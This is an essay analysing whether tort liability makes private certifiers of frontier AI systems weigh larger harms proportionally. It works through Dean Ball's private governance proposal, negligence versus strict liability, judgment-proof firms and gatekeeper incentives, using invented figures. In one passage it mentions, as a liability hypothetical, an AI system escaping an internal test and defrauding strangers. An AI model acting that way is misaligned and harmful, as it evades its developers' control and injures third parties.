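# Does Tort Liability Make AI Certifiers Take Larger Harms More Seriously?

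## The question and the terms it needs

A certifier is a private body that examines a product, a firm or an AI system and declares that it meets a standard. Examples include financial auditors, credit rating agencies and the classification societies that inspect ships. Several laws and proposals would extend certification to the most advanced AI systems, usually called frontier systems, and some would also protect a developer that holds a certificate from lawsuits. California's SB 813 uses the name independent verification organization, or IVO, for a private AI assessor that a government designates or licenses. As with older kinds of certification, the firm being examined usually pays the certifier, while strangers bear much of the loss if the certifier issues a false pass, meaning a certificate for something it should have refused.

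Tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for money, is one possible check on false passes. A larger injury normally supports a larger claim, so a certifier that fears lawsuits should fear the largest harms most. People disagree about whether this reasoning holds for AI certifiers, and for catastrophes that may happen once or never.

### The 2025 exchange

A reader raised the question in 2025 in a comment on an essay by Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at the non-profit Fathom and later worked in the White House. The essay, *Putting Private Governance into Action*, appeared in the newsletter Hyperdimensional and proposed that private bodies certify AI developers in exchange for legal protection. The reader asked what would stop a careless certifier from entering the market and offering as little oversight as it could get away with. Tort seems to imply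 "good calibration", the reader wrote, so what in this scheme would make a private regulator care ten times as much about a risk ten times as large? The reader had in mind SB 1047, a vetoed California bill concerned with very large harms. According to Lawfare, the hazardous capabilities the bill covered included substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage.

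An answer posted in the Hyperdimensional comments named two safeguards. Oversight bodies in each participating state would use their judgment, and the government could withdraw a private regulator's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer under that regulator. Withdrawal would also hurt the state, so a state would do it only if the harm were quite bad. This was supposed to make the private regulator especially careful about major harms.

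The threat of losing its licence gives a certifier a reason to avoid harms above some threshold, but it doesn't settle whether the certifier would take a tenfold larger harm more seriously. The certifier would lose the same licence whether a disaster caused $1 billion or $10 billion in harm. Oversight bodies might draw finer distinctions, but the answer gives no mechanism that would make them.

### Ball's proposal

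Ball gave a fuller version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and can show they are independent of the industry. Developers choose whether to take part. The private body publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them and audits each one yearly. In return, a certified developer is protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (extremely careless), and the private body can also withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke a body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's breaches.

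The essay had offered developers protection from all tort liability in the state. The paper's version still exposes them to tort liability when their own use of a model causes harm, such as when a system escapes from an internal test and defrauds strangers. It also leaves statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws in force.

Ball also mentions the option of ending full protection above some size of harm, say $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that line, the developer would get either no protection or only a presumption that it took reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. This would restore the developer's exposure to liability for the largest harms, where the worry about catastrophe is greatest. But Ball concedes that somebody would have to estimate the damage before a court has done so.

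Ball argues for protecting developers from liability by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and Ball expects AI to be a similar foundation, with a range of misuse as wide as human activity. Ball adds that judges and juries without technical training would otherwise write the field's first real standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Both arguments concern whether developers should be liable for what their customers do, but they do little to explain what keeps a certifier honest once developers are no longer liable.

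### Tort, negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrongful act that injures another person or damages their property. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. If the injured party wins in court, the court orders the defendant to pay money, called damages. Compensatory damages cover the loss, while punitive damages are an additional amount meant to punish especially bad conduct and discourage more of it.

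Ball notes that the great majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and that only about half of the compensation reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. That low share is a serious fault if the goal is compensation, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on what the defendant expects to lose and hardly at all on who receives it. Ball also observes that courts have awarded strikingly different sums for similar harms. This is a bigger problem for deterrence, because it is hard to plan for a penalty that varies at random.

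Lawfare distinguishes two liability rules for AI developers. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it may have to pay even if it took all due care. Courts apply one form of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. If a certifier ran every test a competent certifier would have run and still passed a dangerous model, it would owe victims nothing under negligence and the whole loss under strict liability, assuming they could sue it at all.

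Negligence liability can still make people more cautious as the danger grows, because reasonable care requires more when the risk is greater. A firm that stores dynamite must take more precautions than one that stores bricks. But defendants are liable only for harms they could reasonably have foreseen, which is an awkward limit for AI because nobody has yet seen its worst failures.

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as holding a certificate. A commenter on Hyperdimensional who works in mortgage finance gave an example from that industry. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an American lender is protected from many claims if a loan meets set requirements on documentation, fees, structure and the borrower's debt relative to income. Lenders may still make other loans, but must be much more careful with them.

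Ordinary negligence law already gives standards some weight without going that far. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, and another comment on Hyperdimensional says a company can already cite its compliance as evidence of due care. Despite such evidence, a jury may decide that the industry's standard was too low, but a safe harbor takes that decision away from the jury.

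### What calibration means

Tort exposure is the amount a party can expect to pay in civil suits for harm, given the chance that a court holds it liable and the most it is able to pay. A penalty is calibrated if its expected size rises in proportion to expected harm, so that a party has ten times as much reason to take care when the expected harm is ten times as large.

Let *q* be the chance that a harm occurs and *H* its size in money. Let *p* be the chance that the certifier is liable if the harm occurs, and *D* the amount the certifier then pays. Expected harm is *q* × *H*, and the certifier's exposure is *q* × *p* × *D*. Dividing exposure by expected harm gives (*p* × *D*) / *H*, the certifier's share of the harm. The penalty is calibrated if that share stays the same as *H* grows.

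This example uses invented figures to compare a tort rule with a flat fine that the certifier pays whenever harm occurs. It involves two risks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

| | Harm of $10 million | Harm of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Tort exposure, if the certifier is liable half the time and pays in full | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Exposure to a flat fine of $1 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |

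The tort rule here is calibrated even though the certifier bears only half of the expected harm. A calibrated penalty is proportional to the harm, but it can still be far too small. The flat fine, by contrast, gives the certifier the same reason to prevent either harm.

A certifier's actual tort exposure can differ from the second row of the table because of either *p* or *D*. It may be harder to prove who caused a large, complicated disaster than a small one, which would lower *p*. *D* stops rising once the claim exceeds what the certifier owns, and lawyers call a certifier in that position judgment-proof.

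### From penalty to caution

A calibrated penalty gives certifiers a reason to take care, but the reader who commented on Ball's essay was asking whether they actually would. Whether the penalty leads to care depends on three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Does exposure rise with harm? Statutes, court decisions and balance sheets can settle this without anyone watching how certifiers behave.

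Only a certifier's conduct can show whether it responds to its exposure, and there are grounds for doubting that it does. A commenter elsewhere in the Hyperdimensional thread argued that a catastrophe would ruin most AI developers apart from the technology giants, and that firms tend to ignore risks on that scale because planning for them seems pointless. The commenter compared them to the chipmaker TSMC contemplating an invasion of Taiwan, and appealed to empirical evidence from other industries but cited none, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

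Negligence law can also give a firm a motive to keep quiet about a danger. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay describes a developer that discovers a rare, severe danger that outsiders have missed and that would be expensive to fix. If the developer says nothing, it can later tell a court that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. A certifier that can be sued for negligence could have a similar motive not to look very hard for such dangers.

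A certifier might double its work in response to a legal threat but spend all the extra hours on faults that are common, minor and easy to prove, rather than on the largest harms. The available tools also limit what it can check. One participant in the Hyperdimensional discussion pointed out that most AI standards at the time supported only audits of process, and that concrete technical standards for testing a system probably would not exist for some time. A certifier in that position can confirm that a developer has a procedure for dealing with catastrophic risk, but will struggle to find out whether the procedure works.

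### Direct and indirect exposure

Lawsuits can affect a certifier in two ways. Direct exposure is the certifier's own risk of being sued by the people harmed. Verbruggen's *Regulating Private Regulators* gives the example of a patient who is injured by a medical device that was falsely approved as meeting safety standards, and who sues the private body that approved it. Indirect exposure is the developer's risk of being sued, which affects the certifier only through what the developer demands of it.

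The indirect route works through the developer's liability. A developer that would have to pay for a disaster wants to know about dangerous faults before release, so it has a reason to hire a certifier that finds them, and a certifier known for missing them should lose business. This incentive is imperfect even without a safe harbor, because a developer may also want a certificate to use in its defense in court, and a lenient certifier with a respectable name might serve that purpose well. But as long as a court can question whether the certificate was deserved, the developer still has to pay for harm that follows a false pass.

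A safe harbor removes much of a developer's financial reason to prefer a strict certifier. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to do $200 million of damage, and the developer was careless but not grossly so. Without the certificate, the victims could try to recover the $200 million from the developer. Under the main version of Ball's proposal, they cannot, though they can still sue the criminal, who probably has little money. For this kind of harm, a certificate from a lenient body protects the developer as well as one from a strict body, as long as both bodies keep their licences.

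Some indirect exposure survives, because the developer is still liable for gross negligence and for its own use of its models. The safe harbor removes the rest and does not replace it with direct exposure. None of the seven points in Ball's outline gives victims a claim against the certifier, which answers to the commission that licensed it. Any direct exposure would have to come from the state's general law or from a clause the legislature added.

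### Three positions

Some writers think liability should be the main tool for reducing AI risk, because it increases with the harm. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* holds that tort liability could reduce that risk substantially if lawmakers or courts adopted strict liability and made punitive damages easier to obtain, but Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence is the better rule for general-purpose models. In comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier models, the legal research group LawAI calls safe harbors that limit tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks remains uncertain.

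Others answer that tort fails for the largest harms, because a firm cannot pay for them, and that licensing is needed instead. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) counts this inability to pay among the main reasons frontier firms underinvest in safety, but it proposes fixing liability by making the firms jointly responsible for whatever one of them cannot pay. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Ball borrowed the idea but made it voluntary.

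Sceptics of both approaches doubt that either will discipline a certifier whose customers are the firms it judges, and they want public regulators to keep a direct role. The Dispatch compares private AI governance with the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and objects that its sanctions mostly come after deployment. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, is sympathetic to private governance but worries that a developer that believes its next system will transform the world might not fear lawsuits, and would then have little reason to seek a certificate. Leicht therefore argues that the government must keep the capacity to intervene before release.

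## Theory: when expected damages rise with the size of the harm

Economists who study liability usually begin with an ideal case. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists its assumptions: everyone is rational, self-interested, fully informed and uninsured, markets work, and courts apply liability as the law intends. Under these assumptions, liability leads people to take the right amount of care. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, mostly examines what happens when the assumptions fail. Several fail for certifiers, but the ideal case explains why someone might expect lawsuits to make a certifier take larger harms more seriously.

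### The case for calibration

If a certifier is strictly liable for any harm that follows a false pass, and can pay for it, its expected damages equal society's expected loss, *q* × *H*, where *q* is the chance of harm and *H* is its size.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the standard model of how a party responds to such a bill. Let *x* be the amount it spends on care and *q*(*x*) the chance of harm that remains. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Society does best when this sum is as small as possible:

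*x* + *q*(*x*) × *H*

A strictly liable party that can pay in full bears both the cost of care and the expected harm. Unless it is risk-averse, it therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society, which economists call the efficient level. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

A certifier can respond correctly to a tenfold larger harm without spending ten times as much on care. Suppose it can buy rounds of testing for $100,000 each, and each round halves a chance of disaster that starts at 0.1%. If the disaster would cost $500 million, the expected harm before testing is $500,000. The first round removes $250,000 of that and the second removes $125,000. A third would remove only $62,500, less than its price, so the certifier should stop at two. For a $5 billion disaster, the same reasoning leads to five rounds. The incentive for care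 is ten times as large, but spending rises only two and a half times because each round reduces the expected harm by less than the one before.

Under negligence, the court decides how much care was due. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known rule for this, now called the Hand formula, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). For example, a $200,000 precaution that would remove a one-in-a-thousand risk isn't due when the loss would be $50 million, since the expected loss is only $50,000. It is due when the loss would be $500 million, since the expected loss is then $500,000. A certifier that wants to avoid liability therefore has to take more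 care when the possible harm is larger.

Modern economists apply the formula to each extra precaution, comparing its cost with the extra harm it prevents. This gives the same answer as Shavell's sum. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand used was somewhat different. Jurors may not hear about either version. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. A jury may well expect more care where more is at stake, but the instruction doesn't specify how much more.

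Liability also has a practical advantage over a schedule of fines, because the court measures the harm after it happens and nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance and set a fine for each. Liability matters most for the people whom markets protect least. According to Trout's review of the economic literature, customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, so competition partly protects them. Bystanders have no such influence. If a certified model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer or the certifier.

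### The ceiling on what a certifier can lose

The argument so far has assumed that the certifier can pay. Let *A* be its ability to pay, and let *p* again be the chance that it is liable if the harm occurs. It cannot lose more than *A*, so its exposure is:

*q* × *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person has the same financial reason to avoid the accident as they would if it cost $30,000.

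In this invented example, lax certification adds a 0.1% chance of harm, the certifier has $50 million, and victims always win their case (*p* = 1).

| Size of the harm | Society's expected loss | Certifier's expected loss | Certifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5,000 | $5,000 | 100% |
| $50 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | 100% |
| $500 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% |

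The penalty is perfectly calibrated up to $50 million. Beyond that point it works like a flat fine.

Suppose a $200,000 test would remove the added risk. The test would be worth its cost to society for the two larger harms, where the expected losses are $500,000 and $5 million. But the certifier's own expected loss is at most $50,000, so it never buys the test, leaving aside any threat to its licence.

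The ceiling also distorts the certifier's choice among risks. Suppose it can remove either a 0.2% chance of a $50 million harm or a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion harm, but has time for only one. Society expects to lose $100,000 from the smaller harm and $5 million from the larger one. The certifier also expects to lose $100,000 from the smaller harm, but only $50,000 from the larger one, because it would lose the same $50 million in either disaster and the smaller one is twice as likely. It will therefore work on the smaller harm. Even a well-staffed certifier that fears lawsuits could neglect the larger risk this way.

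A certifier would need $200 million to justify the $200,000 test, since a 0.1% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of $200,000. That is far less than $5 billion, so a certifier can have reason to take one cheap, effective precaution even though it could never pay for the whole disaster. It would still treat the $500 million and $5 billion harms as equal when choosing between them. Lawmakers could raise the ceiling on what a certifier can pay by requiring minimum assets or insurance, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out some firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

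A large company's losses have a ceiling too. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because its loss would stop at $100 million. Ramakrishnan thinks that compensation for some misuses of AI would bankrupt even the richest developers. Still, a liable developer with $100 billion would have reason to weigh every harm in the table in full, and to want a certifier that does the same. A safe harbor that covers the harm removes this indirect exposure and the higher ceiling that comes with it.

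### Why negligence holds up better

Shavell found that having too few assets to pay full damages weakens a party's incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, extra care only makes a payout less likely, whereas under negligence a party that takes the required level of care owes nothing, so the last bit of care needed to meet the standard removes all of its remaining liability.

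The model assumes that courts set the negligence standard at the efficient level of care and that a party below the standard is liable for any harm that follows. A party with very few assets behaves the same way under strict liability and negligence. As its assets grow, it takes more care under strict liability, but under negligence it jumps to the efficient level while its assets are still smaller than the harm it could cause.

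The earlier testing example shows the jump. Each round of testing costs $100,000 and halves the chance of disaster, which starts at 0.1%. Efficient care is two rounds for a $500 million harm and five for a $5 billion harm. The table shows how many rounds a certifier would buy if it minimized its own expected costs.

| Certifier's assets | $500 million harm, strict liability | $500 million harm, negligence | $5 billion harm, strict liability | $5 billion harm, negligence |
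|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $300 million | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $2 billion | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| $5 billion | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Under strict liability, the certifier with $300 million facing the $500 million harm buys one round of testing, because a second would cost $100,000 and reduce its expected damages by only $75,000. Under negligence, stopping after one round would cost it $250,000, with $100,000 for testing and $150,000 in expected damages. Two rounds would cost $200,000 and end its liability, so it buys both.

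When the harm is $5 billion, the same certifier needs five rounds of testing to meet the standard, which would cost $500,000. Buying one round and risking bankruptcy still costs it $250,000, so it buys one round. A tenfold increase in the harm has made it less careful. Under negligence, care can therefore rise with the harm until meeting the standard costs more than risking everything the firm owns, and then fall. A court that required only two rounds would get more testing from this certifier than a court that correctly required five.

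Ramakrishnan relies on Shavell's argument in defending negligence for AI developers. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion chooses between two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release would earn more. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer because it made the safer choice. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection against ruin, which they can't argue under strict liability.

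A second example in the article has numbers that allow a check. A developer with $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion harm and can choose among three safety programs:

- A basic program costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%.
- An advanced program costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%.
- A comprehensive program costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger programs, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. The figures support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one. A developer with the basic program has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, so its expected damages are at most $50 million. The advanced program costs $40 million more, which is worth paying only if the developer expects a court to excuse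 it most of the time. The comprehensive program costs $190 million more and cannot save the developer more than $50 million. Society would gain a great deal from the comprehensive program, but the developer would need about $30 billion in assets before negligence alone made it worth the cost. That is still much less than the $200 billion harm, so Shavell's point holds, but this developer has less than the $30 billion it would need.

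### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

The jump in care under negligence depends on making a careless party pay for all the harm that follows, but courts normally require more proof. As Ramakrishnan explains, a victim must show that a developer skipped a test, that its model then did harm, and that the test would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have held the model back.

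This requirement could remove the advantage of negligence altogether. In the earlier example, the certifier with $300 million skips the second round of tests for a $500 million harm under strict liability. That round would have caught only half of the remaining dangers. If courts could tell exactly which disasters it would have prevented, the certifier would pay only for those, and its expected damages from skipping the round would be $75,000. That is less than the $100,000 the round costs, so the certifier would skip it under negligence too. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* finds that once a model includes this kind of causation, negligence may be worse for society than strict liability, better or no different.

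Courts often relax the causation requirement when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. Ramakrishnan gives the example of missing safety warnings, where judges let a victim reach the jury with fairly weak evidence that a proper warning would have changed anything. In one case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A skipped safety test fits this description well. Where courts are this generous to victims, a careless certifier is again liable for nearly all the harm that follows, which restores the sharp incentive to take care.

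### When care costs money

Shavell's model treats care as effort that doesn't use up a firm's assets, but testing costs money. Trout describes an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that this expense partly offsets the effect of the ceiling on what a firm can pay. Beard reasons that a firm heading for bankruptcy would lose its money to victims anyway, so spending some of it on safety beforehand costs the firm less than it seems to. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If a certifier spends $200,000 on a test and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that victims would have taken that money, the discount is worth $200.

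*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking, finding that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money. If the reversal comes from the same discount, it should matter little for the kind of catastrophe people fear from AI. But it is a reason not to treat the superiority of negligence as settled.

### Harm that follows from reasonable care

Another weakness of negligence, even when everyone can pay, is that a careful party has no reason to count the harm it still causes when deciding how much of a dangerous activity to do. Shavell points out that strict liability gives it a reason to, if it can pay.

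The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this to AI, arguing that a developer is not liable for negligence if its model fails in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's answer seems to fit certifiers better, because their main decision is whether to pass a system, and refusing is a precaution they can always take. A court can therefore ask why a certifier passed a system when it knew that nobody could test for some serious danger.

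### Preventing a disaster and limiting its size

The precautions in the examples above make a disaster less likely, while others make it smaller. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest 2003; journal version 2005) shows that this difference matters a great deal for firms that cannot pay damages in full.

They compare four situations. A careful pilot makes a crash less likely but not less deadly. Someone who makes less noise at night reduces the size of the nuisance. A driver who slows down makes a collision both less likely and less severe. A shipowner can buy navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and, separately, lifeboats to save people if one happens.

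Strict liability leads a firm with limited assets to take too little care when it can only reduce the chance of harm, as in Shavell's model. If the firm can only reduce the size of the harm, it takes either the efficient amount of care or none. A firm that reduces the harm to an amount it can afford pays for all of it, so it has the right incentive to keep the harm small. A firm that leaves the harm above its assets loses everything anyway, so it gains nothing by spending money to make the harm slightly smaller.

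Suppose a certifier with $50 million could require a developer to release a model to a small group of customers first and be ready to withdraw it quickly. The requirement would leave the chance of disaster at 0.1% but reduce the harm. If it shrinks the harm from $500 million to $20 million, society's expected loss falls by $480,000. The certifier's expected damages fall from $50,000 to $20,000, so it will spend up to $30,000 on enforcing the requirement. If the requirement instead shrinks a $5 billion harm to $100 million, society's expected loss falls by $4.9 million, but the certifier's expected damages don't change because either disaster would bankrupt it.

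In general, the firm takes the efficient precaution under strict liability only if *A* is at least *h* + *x*/*q*, where *h* is the size of the harm after the precaution and *x* is the precaution's cost. The term *x*/*q* is very large when disasters are rare. For example, a $200,000 precaution against a one-in-a-thousand disaster adds $200 million to the assets the firm must have.

A certifier resembles the shipowner because it can ask for both tests that prevent failures and measures that contain them. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that an owner with too few assets buys no lifeboats and may even overspend on navigation, because without lifeboats each wreck costs it everything it has. It can overspend in this way when its assets exceed the harm that would remain with lifeboats on board but are too small to make buying lifeboats worthwhile. Their later paper, *When will judgment proof injurers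 take too much precaution?* (2006), describes this as substituting one kind of precaution for the other. By this reasoning, a certifier afraid of lawsuits might demand extensive tests before release and pay little attention to whether anyone could contain a failure afterwards. This is a prediction from the model, and real certifiers may behave differently.

Negligence does better in all four situations. If a court would treat the limited release as due care, a certifier that imposed it would avoid all liability. The certifier would therefore spend up to $50,000 on it, whether the possible harm was $500 million or $5 billion. This is much less than society would want for either harm, but for the larger one it is better than spending nothing. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest expect less clear-cut results in practice, because chance also affects the size of a disaster and firms can rarely control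 it completely.

### Other reasons the penalty may fall behind

A shortage of assets caps the penalty. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest treat the chance of escaping a lawsuit as a separate problem. That chance makes the expected penalty too small, but the expected penalty stays proportional to the harm unless the chance of escape changes with the size of the harm.

The likelihood that victims sue could rise or fall as the harm grows. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $500 loss, while someone with a $5 million loss probably will, so larger harms may bring more suits. But a disaster that costs ten million people $500 each does $5 billion in damage and may produce few lawsuits unless the victims can combine their claims.

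The evidence may also be weaker for the most dangerous releases. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that runs a model on its own servers, and can keep records of how customers use it, with one that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loses that control. If the weights are published, victims of a later cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights makes misuse both more likely and harder to prove, so the riskier choice can bring a lower chance of liability. A certifier that passed the model would benefit from the same lack of evidence.

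Tort law may also leave out part of the harm. It deals mainly with physical injury and property damage, and Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care so that people can recover for some economic and emotional injuries caused by AI models. If a cyberattack stopped payments across a country for a week, much of the loss would fall on businesses that suffered no physical damage. If this kind of loss makes up a larger share of the harm in large AI disasters than in small ones, damages will grow more slowly than the harm.

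An existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future, may leave nobody to bring or pay a claim. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no one can hold the responsible parties to account after such an event. A government could pay for smaller disasters, but not for this one. Even a very rich certifier would face no lawsuit afterward, so tort law gives it no reason to prevent an existential catastrophe beyond its fear of liability for smaller disasters along the way.

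Delay also weakens a penalty. A firm that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a $50 million payment due in ten years as a cost of about $19 million today. If every case took ten years, all penalties would shrink by the same proportion and stay calibrated to the harm. But large cases with many victims and defendants are likely to take longer than small ones, so their penalties would shrink more. A catastrophe may also happen years after the certificate is issued, when the certifier's owners have sold the business.

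The people who decide whether to grant a certificate rarely own everything the certifier could lose. A manager with a job and $2 million in shares can lose roughly that amount, far less than the firm's $50 million. Trout lists short-term incentives for managers, overconfidence and the hope of a government rescue among the forces that can distort a company's choices. Ramakrishnan thinks that sophisticated companies are the most likely to respond rationally to liability, especially when so much is at stake. But rational managers can still give little weight to losses that fall on shareholders or victims, so their pay and ownership matter even if Ramakrishnan is right.

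Finally, liability can give a company a reason not to look for dangers, as Ball's example of the silent developer suggested. Ramakrishnan adds that a record of careful testing may help in court, but it can also help victims prove what caused their injury and show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Certifiers routinely produce this kind of evidence. Strict liability doesn't remove the incentive to avoid looking, because evidence that the company knew of the risk can still raise the award.

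For a certifier's tort exposure to rise in proportion to the harm, and for that exposure to influence its decisions, these conditions have to hold at least roughly:

- The certifier can pay for the largest harm in question. Under negligence, it may need less, provided that meeting the court's standard costs less than risking all its assets.
- Under negligence, courts demand more care as the expected harm grows.
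- Victims of large harms are as likely to sue as victims of small ones, and as able to prove who caused the harm.
- Damages cover the same fraction of a large loss as of a small one.
- Courts, victims and the certifier still exist after the disaster.
- Payment for large harms doesn't take much longer than payment for small ones.
- The people who grant certificates bear personal losses that grow with the damages.
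- Searching for a catastrophic danger doesn't expose the certifier to more liability than ignoring it.

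## Theory: fees, reputation and the threat of losing a licence

A certifier might have to pay for harm it did not cause. The developer builds the system, decides when to release it and earns most of the money from it, while the certifier earns a fee for checking it. Scholars of business law call a party in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the wrong. Kraakman uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign a company's accounts.

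Certifiers in Ball's voluntary scheme have only a weak version of this power. If a certifier refuses a certificate, the developer can still release the system, but without the safe harbor. Under Hadfield and Clark's mandatory scheme, a refusal could keep a system off the market unless another regulator accepted it.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists some well-known flaws of suing gatekeepers such as law firms, investment banks and accountants. Gatekeepers depend on money from the clients they are supposed to watch, and they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongs. A certifier with these incentives might document that it followed every procedure but never run the test most likely to embarrass its client.

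Large deals also involve several gatekeepers at once, which *Multiple Gatekeepers* describes as an interlocking web of protection. An AI release might pass through the developer's safety staff, outside testers, a certifier and an insurer, and each could rely on the others to catch a fault. If courts always made the certifier pay a tenth of the loss, its penalty would be small but would still rise in proportion to the harm. But the certifier's share would shrink as the harm grew if bigger disasters brought in more defendants.

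### How heavy exposure can drive away sound clients

Making certifiers pay more also has a drawback. Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover their liability, and that the higher prices may drive away only law-abiding clients.

In an invented example, ten developers want certificates from a certifier that can't tell them apart. Nine are sound, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 million harm, and one is careless, with a 2% chance. If the certifier is strictly liable, it expects to pay $50,000 for each sound developer and $1 million for the careless one. It has to add the average, $145,000, to every fee.

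Suppose a certificate brings each developer $80,000 in extra profit, and a safe harbor also frees it from paying for harm it would otherwise have to cover in full. The certificate is then worth $130,000 to a sound developer and $1.08 million to the careless one. The sound developers leave, so the certifier has to charge the one remaining client $1 million plus the cost of the certification work. The careless developer will pay that as long as the work costs less than $80,000. Without the safe harbor, the certificate would be worth $80,000 to all ten developers, and none would buy it.

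But Hamdani also argues that liability encourages gatekeepers to monitor their clients. The certifier in the example has a strong reason to buy a test that identifies the careless developer, since turning that developer away removes $1 million of expected damages. The harm from high prices therefore depends on how well a certifier can tell its clients apart, which is a concern for AI because testing methods are immature.

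Heavy exposure can also make a certifier refuse systems that society would want. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits but, even after good testing, carries a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so release is worthwhile. A strictly liable certifier that could pay the whole $5 billion would refuse any fee below $5 million, because it bears the harm and receives none of the benefit. The developer might pay that much. But a certifier with only $50 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $50,000 and it can stay in business charging an ordinary fee. A negligence rule eases the problem, because a careful certifier needs to charge only for its work and for the risk that a court wrongly finds it negligent.

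### When future business outweighs a fee

Some scholars doubt that certifiers need much liability. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that where certifiers stand between producers and purchasers, contract alone should often give them enough reason to screen accurately, although markets may fail. A certificate that nobody trusts is hard to sell, so a certifier has reason to protect its reputation.

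Let *G* be what a certifier gains from one false pass, *V* the value of its future business, and *d* the chance that people discover the false pass and take their business elsewhere. Honesty pays when:

*d* × *V* > *G*

A certifier that makes $10 million a year and discounts future money at 10% has future business worth $100 million. If it could gain $200,000 by skipping a test, it should run the test as long as the chance of discovery is above 0.2%. For common faults, the chance is probably much higher. For a rare catastrophe, though, people may discover the false pass only if the disaster happens. If the chance of that is 0.1%, skipping the test gains the certifier $200,000 and loses it an expected $100,000 in future business.

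Customers would also struggle to learn which certifiers are lax. Suppose two certifiers each cover 100 systems, and each system's yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% under the strict certifier and 0.2% under the lax one. The strict certifier would have a disaster about every ten years and the lax one about every five. Customers could need decades to tell them apart, and by then both certifiers would have changed their staff and methods.

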